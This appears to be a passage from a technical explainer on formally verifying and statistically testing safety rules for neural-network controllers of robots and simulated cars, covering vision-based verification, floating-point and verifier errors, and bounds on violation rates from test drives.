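A verifier can check the two-pedal rule without a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, but it needs one to check a rule against collisions, as a shield does. For a robot without a map, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks simpler rules, such as not moving forward further than the free space ahead, instead of proving absolute safety. A robot could obey this rule at every step and still drive into a position that it cannot leave safely.

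Some sequence rules are easier to check if the policy's inputs include the state of the automaton that tracks the rule. Suppose a policy must not accelerate for two steps after braking. The verifier can fix the automaton's state at "Wait 2" or "Wait 1" and search for other inputs that make the network accelerate. Without that state, the verifier has to link several copies of the network, one for each step, and describe how the sensor readings change between steps. If the network has internal memory, the verifier must also consider every memory state that could arise. Marzari and colleagues warn that current methods tend to include memory states that could never arise, which can produce false counterexamples.

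Camera images make the problem even harder. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car makes 20 decisions a second from 32-by-32-pixel images. Since no formula describes what a camera sees, they replaced the camera with a neural network that generates an image for each distance and speed. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

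The analysis with greyscale images proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. It took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. With colour images, the analysis settled more than 80 per cent of the cells in 550 hours, and the full analysis is estimated to take about 3,600 hours.

These proofs apply to the car with the image generator, and no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera. The colour results also depend on the kind of network that estimates the distance. In about ten hours of computing, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with a conventional image network, but only 55 with a similar-sized network that used attention, the mechanism behind most large language models. A version with 15 times as many weights estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but they proved only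 ten cells safe with it.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats a network's calculations as exact, but a robot's computer rounds them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that idealised models of networks leave out such details of the final system.

In one set of 50 checks on adaptive cruise control at VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, and two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property must have both a proof and a counterexample. The judges accepted both answers, probably because they allow a counterexample to miss the required output by up to 0.0001. For the two-pedal rule, a designer can avoid such borderline cases by verifying the network with a tolerance of 0.019 and using 0.02 in the car.

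Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the main part of the competition, the judges rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one rejected answer, and a tool with a last-minute bug had 955.

### Counting test drives without a violation

If verification isn't feasible, a designer can estimate the violation rate from test drives. This works for networks of any size and for rules that depend on the environment. Suppose the policy breaks the rule in a share *p* of drives. The probability that *n* independent drives contain no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for *p* gives

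$$p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

After *n* drives without a violation, the designer can say with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is no higher than this. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The formula gives these numbers of violation-free drives:

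| Violation rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Above 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Above 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Above one in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

If one violation occurs, the number of drives needed in the first row rises from 45 to 77. A short demonstration proves little. The shielded robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* had no collisions in 18 attempts, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

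That paper argues that testing is infeasible for systems that have to be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Confirming that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 drives without a violation. If each drive lasted ten minutes, one real car would have to drive continuously for almost six years. A thousand simulated cars running in real time would need about two days, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

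The formula assumes that the drives are independent and resemble those the car will make later. Steps within one drive are not independent, so a drive with 6,000 decisions counts as one trial. *Physical AI* warns that even separate robot trials may be related, for instance because they share an operator or a setup.

Testing many networks and keeping the ones that pass also weakens the evidence. Suppose a designer gives each of 60 networks 59 test drives, and every network breaks the rule in 5 per cent of drives. About three will pass all 59 by luck. To get a valid estimate, the designer has to test the chosen network again on new drives. A proof remains valid however many other networks the designer tried first.
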